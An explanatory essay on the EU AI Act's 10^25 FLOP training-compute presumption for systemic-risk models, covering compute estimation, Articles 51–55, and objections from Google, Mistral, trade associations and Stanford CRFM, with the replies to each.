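# Early objections to the EU AI Act's training-compute threshold for systemic risk, and the replies

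## The 10^25 rule and how it works

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on AI. Most of its provisions concern particular uses of AI, such as recruitment or medical devices, but one chapter concerns the large models underneath many of those uses. The Act's term for them is "general-purpose AI models", meaning those that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. In the 2023 debates, most people called them foundation models.

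Every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must, with some exceptions for open-source releases, document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must do much more. The law identifies these models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and a company that disagrees has to show why. In 2023 and 2024, companies, academics and civil society groups objected to this threshold, and some of them objected to any compute threshold, while others defended the 10^25 figure.

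### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training a language model takes an enormous number of them. The computer reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts each next token, measures how wrong the prediction was, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. The parameters are the numbers that make up the model, and there are often hundreds of billions of them. Training compute is the total number of operations over the whole of training.

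The threshold applies to the total number of operations used in training, measured in FLOP, not to the speed of the chips. Chip makers advertise speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and the two are easily confused. A footnote in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024), an early and detailed account of the political deal on the Act, describes FLOP as a measure of processing speed. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) explains the difference using the example of a single chip, which runs at a certain speed and performs a certain total number of operations over a week.

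Nobody has to log the operations one by one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb for large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The formula holds for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for those P counts only the parameters used.

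GPT-3, the model that OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and saw about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Training GPT-3 took about a thirtieth of the threshold compute, and training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times the threshold. Training compute grew about 120-fold between the two models, mostly because of more data. Meta used 52 times as many tokens but only a little over twice as many parameters.

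A company can also estimate training compute from its hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reached in practice. In one of the European Commission's examples, an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours at a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation used about 10^23 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, according to the Commission. At 50% utilisation, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 5.6 million H100 chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips. At the rental price Heim assumes, 1.80 dollars per chip-hour, that would cost around 10 million dollars. Heim calls that price optimistic, and the estimate leaves out staff and the experiments before the final run. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions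 and answers, puts the cost at tens of millions of euros.

These estimates are all inexact, but the Commission lets a company use any method that, in its best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30%. The company must count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so training at lower precision does not reduce the total. The 30% margin doesn't matter for Llama 3.1 405B, but a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 operations could be on either side of the threshold.

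A recital in the Act describes which computation counts toward the threshold. Recitals are numbered paragraphs that come before the articles and guide their interpretation without imposing duties of their own. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the count is cumulative and includes activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. This is harder to apply to techniques such as distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger one's outputs.

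### From a count to a legal class

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This definition sets no test score or date and is relative to what the best models can do. The European Commission also reads it this way and expects the bar to rise. A model that had high-impact capabilities in 2024 may well lack them two years later, even if the model hasn't changed.

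Systemic risk has three elements. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning through products that other companies build on the model. The Commission's questions and answers page gives as examples lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, and loss of control over autonomous models. A biased recruitment tool can do serious harm, but such bias is not specific to the most advanced models, and the Act covers it in its rules on high-risk uses.

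Article 51 connects these definitions to actual models. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out two routes into the class of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk:

- Under Article 51(1)(a), a model belongs if it has high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable technical tools, including benchmarks and other indicators.
- Under Article 51(1)(b), a model belongs if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to that. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

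The 10^25 figure appears in Article 51(2), as an aid to the first route. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. This presumption holds unless someone shows otherwise, and nobody has to test the model first.

The rule therefore relies on two inferences, from compute to capability and from capability to risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, describes compute thresholds as a proxy for capabilities, "which are in turn a proxy for risk", and warns that rules built from nested proxies can drift away from their purpose. Its analysis also shows that crossing the EU threshold is sufficient but not necessary for a model to enter the class, a point often lost in the public argument. A model far below 10^25 can still enter through the second route.

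The fixed number fits a little awkwardly with a definition that moves as the best models improve, because 10^25 FLOP then covers more and more models behind the leaders. To deal with this, Article 51(3) requires the Commission to change the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does so by delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted in the original law, so Parliament and the member states' governments don't have to pass a new one. The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as grounds for a change. Heim accepts the first ground and doubts the second. A better algorithm gets more capability out of the same number of operations, so it changes how much capability 10^25 FLOP represents, whereas better hardware only makes those operations cheaper.

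### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A company whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks of crossing it or of learning that the model will cross it (Article 52(1), on the Commission's *Article 52* page). Learning in advance is the more important trigger in practice, because companies reserve chips and money for a large training run well ahead of time. Recital 112, reproduced on the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu, relies on this planning, and the Commission accordingly expects companies to estimate total training compute before the main run begins. A company planning another Llama 3.1 405B could do the multiplication above on the first day, and the two weeks would start before the model existed. A company whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its total during training and afterwards.

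The notification must give the estimated training compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and describe the estimation method. If the Commission finds out that a company has not sent a notification, it can still classify the model as one with systemic risk and may fine the company.

Article 52(2) allows the company to argue, with its notification, that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. The Commission's guidelines make this exception hard to obtain, and the burden of proof is on the company. The most promising argument is that the model does not match the most advanced ones, which the company should support with benchmark results or, if training is not finished, forecasts of them. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A late starter that uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a mediocre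 model therefore has a fair case, much stronger than that of a company at ten times the threshold.

A company cannot avoid the systemic-risk classification by pointing to filters or other safeguards, since the Commission regards these as ways of managing a risk that is still present. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers a company's argument against classification. If the Commission agrees, the duties end as soon as it informs the company, but the company must notify it again if the relevant facts change substantially.

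Designation works in the other direction, for models that the number misses. Under Article 52(4) the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on the basis of seven criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces:

- the number of parameters;
- the size or quality of the training data;
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
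- the kinds of input and output the model handles, with biological sequences as one example;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is, how well it adapts to new tasks and what tools it can use;
- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model;
- the number of registered end-users.

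Compute is only one of the seven criteria in the annex, and the last two are unrelated to how the model was built. The annex doesn't weight the criteria, and its only figure is the 10,000 business users, so a company cannot work out from it in advance whether the Commission will designate its model. A company that objects to a designation must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of all models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

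Rebuttal and designation are the Act's remedies for models that the threshold misclassifies. Rebuttal is for models above the threshold that should not count as posing systemic risk, and it depends on a company making its case. Designation is for models below the threshold that should count, and it depends on the Commission noticing a model and having the evidence and the will to act.

### The extra duties

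Classification brings the four duties in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, but it does not ban a model or require a licence. The provider, meaning the company that develops the model or has it developed and puts it on the market, must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from developing, releasing or using the model. It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the department of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also protect the model and the machines it runs on against cyberattack. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page adds that the evaluations should take place in particular before the model first goes on the market. This is one reason the rule's defenders favoured a criterion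 that a company can check before release.

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the existing code of practice, which most of the providers concerned have signed. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It says its powers include demanding information or access to a model, ordering measures against a risk, imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and having a model withdrawn from the market.

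How much the threshold matters depends on how burdensome one thinks these duties are. If they are light, and a careful developer would do most of them anyway, then including a few harmless models is a minor error. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious one, at least until the Commission designates it. Someone who thinks the duties are heavy will consider it worse to include harmless models than to miss a dangerous one.

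### The debate of 2023 and the American threshold

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mostly with narrow, single-purpose systems in mind, and its draft placed few duties on developers of the underlying models. The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched at the end of November 2022, made this approach hard to maintain. By October 2023 the negotiators were discussing tiered proposals, with some duties for all foundation models and more for the most powerful. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and asked for codes of conduct instead. A compromise text in a 2023 note of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, kept a special class for models with systemic risk, defined at first by training compute and the number of business users. Negotiators reached a political deal on 8 December 2023 that included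 two tiers and the 10^25 presumption, as Kutterer reported from a leaked draft the following month. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended many other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change Articles 51 to 55.

Critics often discussed the EU threshold alongside the US one in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. When Heim wrote in April 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10^26.

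The American threshold was ten times as high as the European one and was a placeholder until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions. As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out, a general-purpose model had to be reported only if its training compute exceeded 10^26 operations, with no equivalent of the EU's designation under Annex XIII. The objection that a bare number misses dangerous small models therefore applied more strongly to the American rule than to the European one. President Trump revoked the executive order that set the American threshold in January 2025.

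Critics in 2023 and 2024 made four main objections to the European rule. First, they argued that training compute predicts a model's capabilities poorly, and the harm it will cause even less well. Second, they said developers can make a model considerably more capable after training by fine-tuning it, giving it tools or prompting it better, all of which adds almost nothing to the compute count. Third, they argued that a fixed threshold gives companies a reason to arrange their training to stay under it. Fourth, they said the EU never published a justification for choosing 10^25 over any other figure.

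## Google's October 2023 paper and the companies' objections

Google made the most detailed early case against compute thresholds, about two months before the deal that included the 10^25 figure. The tiered plan then under negotiation had special duties for "very capable foundation models" and "general purpose AI systems at scale". Around mid-October 2023, Google sent member states a position paper on this plan, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, had obtained company papers through freedom-of-information requests, and its report *Byte by byte* (2023) made Google's paper public.

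Google asked the negotiators to reject only the "at scale" tier, which it thought overlapped with the rest of the law. The campaign group wrongly reported that Google wanted them to reject the tier for advanced foundation models. Google's first preference was for the law to regulate general-purpose AI only where someone uses it in a high-risk application, and for the Commission to work with industry and outside experts on a separate code of practice for the most advanced models. If the law had to contain an extra tier, Google wanted to define it by the models' performance rather than by compute, the amount of training data or the number of users.

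### Compute and capability

Google accepted that larger models tended to be more capable for the time being. But it said this holds only while the architecture (the arrangement of a model's parts), the training algorithm (the procedure that adjusts its parameters) and the dataset stay the same. Developers keep changing all three, and a good change gives better performance with fewer operations. Google therefore called compute and model size "noisy and imprecise proxies".

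The premise is sound, and the Act's drafters accepted it, since they included better algorithms among the grounds on which the Commission must revise the threshold. But it isn't enough to support Google's conclusion that compute is "unsuitable". Better methods spread between companies, and a company that finds one will usually run it on as many chips as it can afford. The models trained with the most compute can therefore remain among the most capable, even as the capability achievable with 10^25 operations keeps rising.

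Google also criticized the belief that performance rises linearly with FLOP. But a threshold can work without a linear relationship, as long as models above it strongly tend to be more capable than models below it and there is some way to correct the exceptions. Google anticipated part of this reply, saying that even a regularly updated threshold could overlook models that present a risk.

### Two models with the same compute

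Google argued that compute is a poor indicator of risk by comparing two hypothetical models trained with the same number of FLOP. The first model's developer checks the data for bias, accuracy and gaps, tests the model continuously for safety and keeps evaluating it after release. The second model's developer does much less of this, so the first model is much safer.

That is true. But if each model took 3 × 10^25 operations, the Act as it now stands would presume that both pose systemic risk. Both companies would have to evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The careless company would still have most of this work to do, since only the careful one has already done much of it. Compute can't be used to tell which model is safer, but under the Act it determines that both must undergo tests that could. A trigger for testing doesn't have to predict the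 result of the test, and Heim defends compute on this ground, as a way to pick out models for further scrutiny.

The example also doesn't support Google's conclusion that a compute threshold would leave "less powerful but potentially unsafe models" outside the law. Two models trained with equal compute always fall on the same side of the threshold. To show this, Google needed examples of dangerous models trained with little compute.

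Google and the Commission disagreed about whether a company's precautions should affect how the law classifies its model. Google favoured performance tests partly because they take account of safety features. Under such a test, a careful company's model might avoid the stricter tier, which would reward the company for its care. The Commission later took the opposite position in its guidelines, where safeguards do not remove a model from the class. Google's own paper contains a good argument for the Commission's position. In it, Google warned that some ways of releasing a model allow others to remove its built-in safety filters. A classification that depended on those filters would be wrong once somebody removed them.

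### LoRA, LLaMA and Mistral 7B

Google named one technical advance, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), as evidence that developers could maintain performance with fewer FLOP. It described LoRA as an innovation in gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training. LoRA is actually a way to reduce the computing resources needed for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a particular purpose. Instead of adjusting every parameter, as in ordinary fine-tuning, the developer freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of new ones alongside them.

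LoRA greatly reduces the number of parameters that need training. A block of a model with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million parameters. A typical use of LoRA adds two strips to the block, each 4,096 by 8, and trains only their 65,536 parameters, about 0.4% of the original number.

The reduction in arithmetic is much smaller, because the frozen parameters still take part in every calculation. About two of the six operations per parameter per token calculate how each parameter should change. LoRA avoids most of these, so it cuts computation by about a third. Its main benefit is needing far less memory.

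More importantly, LoRA applies after the expensive part of training is over. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens in the ordinary way would take

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^9 ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP,

which is less than a hundredth of one percent of what Meta spent on training the model. A method that made this step entirely free would leave the total practically unchanged. LoRA is therefore poor evidence that developers can reach a given capability with less training compute. It is better evidence for another objection to the threshold, that people can alter a model cheaply once it exists.

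Google's other examples were LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, and Mistral 7B, the first model from the French start-up Mistral AI. Google said both performed surprisingly well for their size. Size here means the number of parameters, and training a small model on a lot of text can take as many operations as training a large one on little. Google's paper links to a 2022 study by DeepMind, its own AI laboratory, that shows more directly that the same number of operations can produce different levels of capability, depending on how a developer uses them. DeepMind trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed an earlier model with 280 billion parameters that had been trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute.

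Mistral 7B is the best example in the paper of a model that a threshold would miss. With seven billion parameters, it would have needed about 240 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, roughly fifteen times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. It also had few safeguards. According to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), it gave detailed instructions for making a bomb, which Meta's, OpenAI's and Google's models refused to do. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, said this "was not a mistake". He thought the best way to make AI safe was to build a model that can answer anything and then instruct it on what it may answer.

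Google was therefore right that a model far below the threshold can behave dangerously, but this does not settle whether the law should put such a model in its strictest class. Under the Act, systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and Mistral 7B was not one of them. Google's proposed tier for models with "materially new capabilities" would also have excluded it, because it was a small model whose distinguishing feature was its lack of refusal training.

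Google also mentioned distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. This is a harder case for any compute threshold, because the smaller model gains some of the larger one's ability, and its developer may have carried out very little of the computation behind that ability.

### Crash tests

Google proposed judging models by their outputs, through benchmarks and other evaluations, instead of using thresholds. It compared these evaluations to crash tests for cars, which show what happens to the passengers whichever steel or welding method the manufacturer has used. Similarly, an evaluation could show what a model does, including the effect of any safety measures, without anyone having to count the operations used to train it.

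This is a persuasive account of what regulators ultimately want to know, but in 2023 the tests did not exist in a form that a law could use. Google itself said that evaluations were "not commonly established or defined" and that any indicators written into the Act would soon be out of date. It wanted the law to state only the objective and to leave the choice of tests, the definition of the models covered and the measures against risk to voluntary codes or similar forums.

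The comparison with cars counts against this part of the proposal. Before carmakers in the EU can sell new models, they must put them through crash tests to a standard set by public authorities. Google called it disproportionate to require testing before launch or continuously afterwards, and said the same of a general mandate for outside experts to probe models for weaknesses. It preferred that companies choose their own approach to such probing and disclose their methods and procedures, without having to share the results. Its reasons included a shortage of qualified testers and the danger of publishing a model's vulnerabilities, but its proposal would still have required less of AI companies than crash-test rules require of carmakers.

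Another problem with using performance tests to decide which AI models must undergo thorough evaluation is that somebody has to test all the plausible candidates first. Carmakers don't face this problem because they test every new type of car. A compute threshold avoids it because a company can estimate compute before training begins.

Google also conceded that capabilities "remain different from risk", since a weaker model can do more harm if someone uses it in a sensitive area or for a malicious purpose. A capability test, like compute, is therefore a proxy for risk. It is probably a closer one, because it does not require inferring ability from the number of operations, but both require inferring harm from ability.

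The final law gave Google part of what it had asked for. Benchmarks can bring a model into the systemic-risk class, as Kutterer notes, and there is a code of practice. But the duties behind the code are binding, and they apply to a model's developer even if no one uses the model for something high-risk.

### Objections to any duties on models

Much of the industry's opposition in autumn 2023 had little to do with how to measure a model. Microsoft was the large company most comfortable with a special tier. In a paper dated 13 October, which Corporate Europe Observatory also obtained, it asked legislators to focus "only on the most capable category of models". Microsoft's proposal would have exempted all weaker models from obligations, but it accepted that a few developers should have duties because of what their models can do.

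Mistral rejected that principle. In a statement quoted on a programmer's blog on 16 November (Willison, 2023), Mensch compared a foundation model to an engine and to the programming language C. He argued that the law should treat models as it treats C, which is legal even though the malware people write in it is banned. No choice of metric or threshold could meet this objection, because Mensch opposed regulating the model at all. A month earlier he had told Sifted's conference that responsibility for safe distribution "lies with the application maker", while companies like Mistral should supply the tools for making applications safe.

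One weakness of the analogy with C is that the language doesn't teach anyone how to write malware, whereas Mistral 7B provided the bomb instructions itself. And when a company publishes a model for anyone to download, the person who builds the application may also be the one who intends the harm. *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gave a more commercial answer to the demand to regulate only uses. It argued that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models, so the model is already a product in its own right.

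Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, co-founded Mistral and advised it on public affairs until February 2024. He made the clearest statement on compute itself from anyone connected with the company much later, in sworn evidence to a French parliamentary committee in May 2026. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026) records him saying that it made no sense to regulate a technology's power regardless of its purpose, when the same power might be used to study clouds, develop medicines or recommend cat videos. He had no objection to heavy duties on companies in risky fields, or on those with enough users to be important to the whole market, but he objected to using compute as the trigger. He also expected powerful models to become easier for small companies to train.

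O also told the committee that a developer must request authorisation above a certain level of training compute, but the Act requires the developer to notify the Commission, not to get its permission.

The trade associations were less specific. DigitalEurope's *Let’s give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023) said that the concept of "very capable" or "high-impact" models "cannot be measured and is not future proof". The statement, dated 23 November, had 33 signatories, most of them national industry associations, and did not mention compute. If capability cannot be measured, that is a reason to use something that can be, and compute is the obvious candidate. The complaint that the concept is not future proof has more force against a fixed compute threshold. DigitalEurope wanted to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency standards and keep the rest of the Act focused on high-risk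 uses, rather than find a better criterion.

Four days later, six technology associations published a joint statement, DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023). They too said that the law should regulate uses according to risk, but they also raised an objection to the proposed measures that a legislator could have acted on. They said the criteria for "highly capable" or "high impact" models had no clear link to risk, and that any technical measure should follow from a thorough assessment of the scientific consensus and from consultation with industry, academics and civil society. A published study showing why a particular amount of compute was a sensible threshold would have partly answered the associations, but it would not have answered Mensch.

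### Who would bear the duties

All these organisations had money at stake. Google and Microsoft sold access to large models, and a rule confined to high-risk uses would have shifted more of the compliance work to their customers. DigitalEurope represents Google, Apple, Airbus and SAP, according to Digital Watch's *Tech giants and digital associations warn EU against overregulation of AI*. Mistral had raised 105 million euros four weeks after its launch. VentureBeat reported that Cédric O said in October 2023 that the Act "could kill" the company or allow it to grow, depending on the final text.

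The companies also had good access to the people writing the law. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 with companies and trade associations and 12 with civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later argued that Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha had decisively influenced the outcome by winning over their governments. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying.

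Some of Google's technical arguments are right, and none of this makes the others wrong. It matters more for the companies' claims about cost, which outsiders could not easily check. Stanford CRFM, a university research centre on foundation models, observed at the time that developers' views on cost could not be separated from their interest in light regulation, and asked them which items were especially onerous. DigitalEurope gave one figure, estimating that it would cost a company of 50 people well over 300,000 euros to put a single AI product on the market. Because that estimate is for a small business selling a product with AI in it, it is of little use for judging the burden on the developer of a very large model.

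Mistral's later statements suggest that the burden was bearable. After the deal, Mensch told *Le Monde* that the Act was "perfectly manageable for us", as Corporate Europe Observatory noted. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*, reported that Mensch still thought the law premature and too focused on technology, but no longer considered it Europe's biggest problem. Mensch told the same French committee that Mistral had a compliance team of five, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). The team also handled data protection and copyright law, and the company by then had 1,000 employees and a valuation of 12 billion euros.

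Mensch told the committee that such costs deter new founders even if Mistral can absorb them. This is plausible for EU regulation as a whole but less convincing as an objection to the 10^25 threshold, because a company that can pay for a training run of that size already has tens of millions of euros.

Smaller technology companies did not all share the start-ups' view. In *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, explains that small AI developers lack the money and technical resources to train the models underlying the most advanced systems, so many of them depend on a handful of suppliers. The Alliance feared that if the law placed no duties on those suppliers, the work of compliance would pass to their customers.

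In early December 2023, days before the deal on the AI Act, European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* asked for binding rules on large, dominant developers, including third-party assessment, and for lighter treatment of start-ups and medium-sized firms. The proposal served the interests of the Alliance's members, as Google's served Google's. It would have identified "very large" models by three thresholds, for computing power, end-users and business users. The Alliance's president, Oliver Grün, wanted to regulate foundation models only where they dominate the market, and the numbers of end-users and business users are better measures of dominance than training compute. The Alliance did not particularly favour compute as a sign of dangerous capabilities.

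## Stanford's proposal to classify models by their impact

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted the law to count a model's users because it saw a large user base as a sign of market power. Researchers at Stanford University also wanted to count users, in their case because they thought governments should scrutinize most closely the models that most affect people's lives. They considered training compute a poor guide to which models those are.

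Rishi Bommasani, of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), made this case in two posts during the last weeks of the negotiations. *Drawing Lines*, which Bommasani wrote alone in November 2023, discusses the general question of how to divide foundation models into tiers. *Towards Compromise*, which CRFM published on 1 December, proposes specific rules for the Act. Bommasani wrote it with four co-authors, including Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

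### Ways of drawing the line

Bommasani returned to the comparison of tiers in 2025, as a lead writer of a report that California's governor had requested. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, sort thresholds into four kinds according to what they measure:

- the developer, for example its number of employees;
- the cost of building the model, including training compute;
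- the model itself, for example its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities;
- the model's impact, for example its number of commercial users.

They advise legislators to start from the purpose of the rule. If legislators want to spare start-ups, they can use head count or revenue. If they want to stop people misusing a dangerous ability, they can test for that ability. If they worry about large-scale disruption or harm once a model is widely used, they can measure its impact. Compute doesn't correspond directly to any of these purposes, and legislators have used it as a proxy for capability, the risk of misuse, later harm or some mixture.

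The California report cites *Drawing Lines* and later work by others to argue that compute is an easy first filter for finding developers who may deserve a closer look, but that it has limited power to predict risk because it doesn't reflect how a model is distributed and adopted.

*Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which CRFM is part of, notes that the better-documented harms from openly released models include sexual images of children and intimate images of people who had not consented. People made these images with image generators, which take vastly less compute to train than the models that legislators were proposing to license. This is good evidence that a compute threshold misses some real harms. An impact threshold might miss them too, because customer counts don't include the people who make such images.

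### The proposal of 1 December

By the time of the second post, the negotiations had stalled. Parliament wanted requirements for foundation models, the Commission had proposed two tiers, and the member states disagreed among themselves. Stanford CRFM offered a text between these positions, which it described as a compromise rather than its idea of the best possible law.

Every commercial foundation model would belong to a generic tier. Its developer would register it in a public EU database and publish a report on its data, training compute in FLOP, energy use, capabilities, risks and test results. The Stanford researchers thought disclosing compute would add very little burden, because developers already track it for business reasons. They wanted compute to be public, but they didn't want it to decide which models got the heavier duties.

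Those duties would apply to a "high-impact" tier. Developers there would have to test their models adversarially and send the results to the AI Office, give independent auditors access, follow rules on training data and security, and report harms to a central platform. A model would enter this tier only after it had shown a significant effect on society. The authors suggested seven quantities as approximate measures of that effect:

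1. customers or organisations paying for the model;
2. AI applications built on it;
3. high-risk AI systems built on it;
4. total users of all those applications;
5. total users of the high-risk systems;
6. high-risk areas, such as employment, in which those systems operate;
7. queries to the model.

They put no figure on any of these because, they said, too little was public about how widely people used each model to know what level would make sense. They wanted the Act to state the principle and the AI Office to set the threshold, with outside advice and the power to change it quickly. They were wary of leaving the job to standards bodies, which a small group of companies might dominate. Stanford's proposal would still have faced the complaint that nobody had justified the number, because the AI Office would have had to find one and defend it with little data on use.

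### Counting through a register

A developer knows how many customers pay for its model. For the three measures that concern high-risk AI systems, Stanford CRFM proposed that companies with such systems be required to register them in the EU database and declare which foundation models, if any, each system depends on.

Suppose the database entries for a recruitment tool, an exam-marking tool and a credit-scoring tool all list the same model. Anyone can then see that three high-risk systems in three areas rely on it. If each entry also includes the number of users, the AI Office can add up the numbers, although a person who uses two of the tools will be counted twice. The other measures (all applications, users and queries) are harder to obtain, because developers would have to cooperate with the platforms that distribute their models, or officials would have to investigate the market themselves.

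The use of open models is particularly hard to measure, because anyone can download one and the developer has no list of customers. The proposal compared them to scientific papers. A scientist who publishes a paper openly can't follow everyone who uses it, but later papers cite it, and Google Scholar publicly counts those citations. If product makers had to declare every foundation model they relied on, the uses of each model could be counted in the same way.

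Bommasani and other Stanford researchers had already tried to map such dependencies by hand. By 16 March 2023, *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023) covered 262 datasets, models and applications from 63 organisations, with 356 links between them, such as Microsoft's search engine Bing relying on GPT-4. Only 70 of the entries were applications. Around the same time, for GPT-4 alone, Stanford HAI named Morgan Stanley, Khan Academy, Duolingo and Stripe as companies with products or services that ran on the model. A few researchers can show what such a map looks like, but they can't keep it complete for a whole market.

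One weakness of the comparison with citations is that scientists cite earlier work because their colleagues expect it and notice when a reference is missing, whereas a company may prefer to keep its supplier secret, and outsiders often can't tell which model a product uses. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it covered them, so many disclosed nothing. A register of dependencies could fail in the same way unless somebody checked the entries.

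### Two models under the two rules

Take a small model with 8 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 3% of the EU threshold. Twelve thousand companies in the EU have built the model into their products, and 200 of these products are high-risk systems, mostly for recruitment and education. A second company has just finished training a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold, and has not released it.

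Under the Act, the small model is not presumed to pose systemic risk, though the Commission could still designate it. With more than 10,000 registered business users, the model would count as having a high reach. But reach is only one of the criteria in Annex XIII, so the Commission would have to decide whether the model's capabilities or impact matched those of the most advanced models. The large model's developer, by contrast, must notify the Commission even though nobody outside the company has used the model, and should evaluate it before putting it on the market.

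Stanford's rule would very probably put the small model in the high-impact tier, depending on where the AI Office set the threshold. The large model would score zero on all seven measures. Its developer could sell it after making only the disclosures required in the generic tier, and would have no legal duty to test it adversarially until enough people were using it.

Which result is better depends on the harm. If the small model tends to rank applicants with foreign names lower, the same fault can appear in many recruitment tools at once. Regulators call a bank systemically important in a similar sense, a comparison that Bommasani and colleagues also draw. If the large model can help someone make a biological weapon, this should be discovered before release, when the model still has no customers.

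The Act deals with bias in a recruitment tool mostly through its rules for high-risk systems, which apply to the companies that make the 200 products. Stanford CRFM thought it short-sighted to put the whole burden on such companies, because model developers often have more bargaining power and can use contracts to leave their customers with the responsibility.

### Late measurement and Google's case against counting users

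Timing is the most serious problem for Stanford's proposal, and it affects more than testing. The proposed duties for high-impact models included training only on properly governed datasets and designing the model to save energy. By the time a model has enough users to qualify, its developer has already chosen the data and used most of the energy for training. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a developer can hardly follow rules for training data if it learns only after release that they apply.

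An established company could often predict that its next model would qualify, for example if its last one had a hundred million users, and prepare accordingly. A newcomer has no such record. And if a company publishes a model for download, it cannot recall the copies when a test reveals a danger six months later. ORCG's *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, a research note from the time of the negotiations, favoured starting with compute partly because authorities can measure, verify and trace it, though the note also anticipated that other measures would supplement compute later.

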